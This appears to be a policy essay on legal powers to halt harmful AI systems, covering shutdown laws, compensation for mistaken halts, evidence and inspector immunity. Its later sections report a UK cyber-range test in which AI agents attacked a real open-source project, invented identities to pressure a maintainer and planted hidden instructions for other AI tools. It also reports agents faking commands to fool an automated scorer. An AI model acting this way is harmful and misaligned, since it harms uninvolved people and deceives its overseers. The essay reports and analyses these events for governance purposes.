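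The analysis then covered what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. Someone could have switched the system off, but nobody had a clear right or duty to do so. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly technical.

The water example involves both agents and physical danger, so a new legal power might achieve little by itself. An official could order the company to stop one customer's agents and find that it can only switch off all its customers' agents at once, or that the agents have already copied themselves elsewhere. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure the agents run on. Supervisors and independent evaluators would also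 get an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

The 80% figure warrants caution. Fixing the protocol beforehand prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two models catches some careless coding. But models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Judging whether a stop was possible also means guessing about something that didn't happen, often from a news story that doesn't mention an off switch.

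Selection bias is a bigger problem. A collection of harms may leave out systems that somebody stopped before they hurt anyone, so the figure doesn't show that people fail to stop 80% of dangerous systems. The reversal could also partly reflect reporting, since investigators of a car crash describe the machinery in more detail than a journalist describes the software behind a fake video. The general pattern is still plausible, because a platform can delete a fake video in seconds if someone tells it to, while a moving vehicle needs a safe way to stop.

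Little of this is settled in law. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may press the button, when they may press it, and who is accountable if nobody presses it in time. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

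### Emergency powers in Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam have gone further than the American states. Perez cites Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which lets the head of a central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" of AI services to prevent urgent danger to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. This power would suit the water case, where a change in chlorine dosing could injure people that night. It would be much harder to use against a theft of model weights, because the danger to life might be months away.

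Korea's separate AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter a company's premises to investigate suspected violations. An official who suspects a danger but no violation may have no right to enter under that law, even though the danger could justify a request to shut the service down. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has the same imbalance.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to act first after a serious incident. They must quickly fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment "when necessary," a standard that gives them much more discretion than one requiring a danger to life. This lets them act faster, but it also makes the power easier to abuse, particularly in a one-party state where courts are unlikely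 to overrule the government.

Vietnam also requires the organisation that deployed a high-risk AI system to compensate the victim when the system injures someone even though everyone followed the rules. The organisation may then recover the money from the developer if their contract allows. The victim doesn't need to work out who was at fault. The rule is hard on a small deployer that couldn't have known about a fault in the model, but the deployer, unlike the victim, can at least negotiate with the developer beforehand.

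### Models with no single operator

All these powers work only if there is a company to receive the order. If the intruder at the water utilities were running a freely downloadable model on a private computer, no company would have the logs or an account to suspend. The original developer couldn't recall the model either. The attacker would be answerable for the intrusion under ordinary criminal law, but someone would have to find them first.

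The developer's responsibility is much less certain. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. It would also treat releasing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. These rules apply at the right moment, because release is the developer's last chance to control the model. But the bill's main reporting duties cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A small group that downloads a model, removes its safeguards and reposts it would fall far below both thresholds.

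European victims may soon find it easier to claim compensation from a commercial developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for that product. A resident injured by a commercial agent built on a free model could therefore claim against the company selling the agent, but would have no such claim if the injury came from a hobbyist's copy. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a water utility could not use it in either case.

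The exemption has a good justification. Most volunteers who publish free software would stop if they could lose their homes over a stranger's misuse of it, and many defenders rely on that software. The argument is weaker for a large company that releases a frontier model for free to win customers for its other products. Courts will probably have to decide whether such a release counts as commercial.

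Perez wants emergency authority over infrastructure because the cloud host is the practical place to intervene when a downloaded model runs on rented servers. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, the only remedy left is to protect the targets.

### False alarms and compensation

An operator with a known address has the opposite problem, because officials can easily reach it even when it has done nothing wrong. In March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that someone had poisoned Chilean fruit with cyanide. Food and Drug Administration inspectors found traces in two grapes in Philadelphia, and the agency kept Chilean fruit off the American market for several days. Growers and importers sued, alleging that the laboratory had bungled its tests. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the discretionary function exception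 barred their claims, because the decision to block the fruit was a policy judgement even if the tests behind it were flawed.

An AI company would have the same difficulty after a mistaken halt. It could argue instead that the government had taken its property and owed compensation under the Constitution. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building houses was not automatically a taking, so a claim over a 45-day suspension of a model would be hard to win.

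Fairness is one reason to pay anyway. If the public benefits when officials act on a 24% chance of an attack, it should also bear the cost when no attack was coming. Compensation also encourages cooperation. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers market value for flocks it orders destroyed because of bird flu, which gives farmers a reason to report sick birds early. An AI company that expected to recover its costs would have less reason to hide a suspicious log entry.

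The argument against making officials pay for mistakes is that they will hesitate when they should act. How serious this problem is depends on the measure. If the chance of a real attack is 1.8%, about 55 log searches find nothing for each one that finds an attack. If each search costs the company $50,000, reimbursing all 55 comes to $2.75 million, a small amount compared with the $300 million that finding a real attack was worth in the earlier example. The US government already reimburses communications companies under the Stored Communications Act for the reasonable cost of searching their records.

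Halts are far more expensive. At a 24% chance of a real attack, officials would order about three mistaken halts for each justified one. If a halt costs the company $5 million a day and lasts 18 days, compensation for the mistaken halts would come to nearly $280 million per justified halt. If officials checked their evidence and lifted the halt after one day, compensation would be about $15 million. A government that had to pay would therefore have a reason to keep halts short.

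A sensible scheme would reimburse the full cost of a search and part of the losses from a mistaken halt. The money should come from a central fund rather than the inspecting agency's budget, so that an official doesn't ignore a warning in December because the year's money has run out. Operators should lose some or all of the payment if they caused the false alarm or prolonged it, for instance by refusing a ten-minute log search that would have cleared them. The bird-flu scheme similarly excludes farmers who broke the rules on moving or handling their animals.

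### Leaked secrets

A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year under the Trade Secrets Act. These penalties may deter deliberate leaks, but they don't compensate the company, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the Act. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court accepted that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. An agency should promise confidentiality in writing before an inspection, because that promise could be the company's best basis for a claim.

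A company can sue a private inspector for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it may recover very little, because the $2 billion leak in the earlier example would bankrupt almost any inspection firm. Compulsory insurance would help with this. The company would also have to prove that the leak came from the inspector and not from one of its own employees, so both sides need a log of who opened which file. The log also protects an inspector from a false accusation.

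Customers are worse off than the company. A customer whose medical questions were on an inspector's lost laptop never signed an agreement with the inspector and may not even know that an inspection took place.

### Missing and altered evidence

Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, under the same law that prosecutors used against Cruise. The offence requires intent, so the company in the water example would have committed no crime if it let its logs expire after 30 days as usual, before anybody told it about an attack.

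Under the federal rules for civil cases, a company that should have expected a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records may have to make up for the loss. A court can assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that keeps few records therefore does better in court than one that keeps thorough records and hands them over. A legal minimum for record-keeping would remove much of that advantage.

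AI agents can change evidence without anyone wanting them to, which is a newer problem. The agents that faked commands during the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool an automated scorer. No human intended to obstruct anyone, so prosecutors have no one to charge with obstruction. But the operator chose to let its agents write to their own records, and it seems fair to make it bear the consequences. For example, a court could resolve doubts about a record against an operator that could have kept a copy its agents couldn't change.

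### The UK test that reached real people

The July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest recent case of an examiner causing the kind of incident it was looking for. AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must break in and find a protected piece of data. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As was common practice, AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

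In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. In the worst run, the agent failed to solve the challenge as intended and decided to attack through a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted malicious code and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

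The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had never told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because it had thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. AISI had not designed its monitoring to follow the test in real time. It also acknowledged that, as models improved, it had been too slow to revisit its earlier judgement that the risk of open internet access was acceptable.

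The model's behaviour was a separate cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up experiments. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

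With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample when the researchers let it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", because Mythos 5's bad arguments always favoured continuing. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools.

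Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in at most 8%. Anthropic's later models did much better, but they suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

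These results help divide the blame between the model and the test's design. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, against 0% to 13% for three other models. The models all started from the same position, so the model itself mattered a great deal. But no model could have reached GitHub if AISI had restricted its internet access.

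Either party could still try to blame the other. According to thezvi, a critic of Anthropic pointed out that the company told Congress other hacking incidents involving Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that position. AISI was running the UK test, but The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement, which may be true, that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

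The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, which the law only partly settles. People can sue the UK government for negligence only if they have suffered damage, and the maintainer lost mostly time and trouble. If the maintainer had accepted the code, anyone whose computer it infected could have cited AISI's own admissions. A claimant in the United States would also have had to overcome the UK's immunity as a foreign state. Criminal hacking laws generally require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at AISI knew until the alarm went off.

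No one with legal powers led the public investigations. AISI, which belongs to a government department, investigated its own test, and Anthropic investigated its own model. They shared findings and let a few researchers at each organisation analyse unredacted transcripts. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. These arrangements are good, but they are voluntary. OpenAI's were voluntary too, and it kept its own response to the warnings out of its investigators' scope. AISI also gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the companies, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

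An emergency inspector who recreates an attack could easily repeat AISI's mistake. The October experiments avoided it by having a simulator invent the response to every command, so nothing the models did reached the internet. The drawback is that simulated responses are less realistic. In the wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it is hard to know what it would have done with real ones. An inspector who needs a more realistic test could allow connections only to machines the inspector or operator controls, and should have someone watching who can stop the test.

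### Whether inspectors should be immune

Emergency inspectors have to make quick decisions with poor evidence, against companies that can afford to sue them for years. That is the argument for giving them immunity, though a case like AISI's may make it look like a bad idea. A reviewer on a modest retainer who has to vote at 1:40 a.m. shouldn't have to worry about losing their house over a yes vote. If reviewers can be sued over an unnecessary inspection but not over a missed attack, they will tend to vote no. Judges have immunity for their rulings for much the same reason.

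The objection is that immunity leaves the loss with whoever the inspector hurt, who may be a software maintainer or a bank customer with no part in the dispute. Immunity also weakens one of the few incentives to be careful, and carelessness caused both METR's data exposure and AISI's incident.

The FRONTIER Act bill shows how hard it is to get a verifier's incentives right. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, although this would do nothing for anyone the model had harmed. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This is better than punishing verifiers for a developer's failure to act, but the safest course for a verifier would be to list every conceivable fault and recommend a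 remedy for each. An official with little time to read a long list would then struggle to find the recommendation that mattered.

The case for immunity is strongest for judgements, such as whether a warning was credible or which logs to search. It is much weaker for handling data and running tests, where inspectors can follow known precautions and have time to prepare them. A statute could protect inspectors personally in both cases unless they acted recklessly or in bad faith, and make the government pay people injured by careless handling or testing. US law already works partly like this for federal employees, since the government replaces them as defendant when someone sues over their negligence at work. Congress would have to extend this arrangement to private contractors, who aren't covered. It would also have to waive the discretionary function exception for these claims, or the government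 could argue that leaving a system connected to the internet during a test was a policy judgement.
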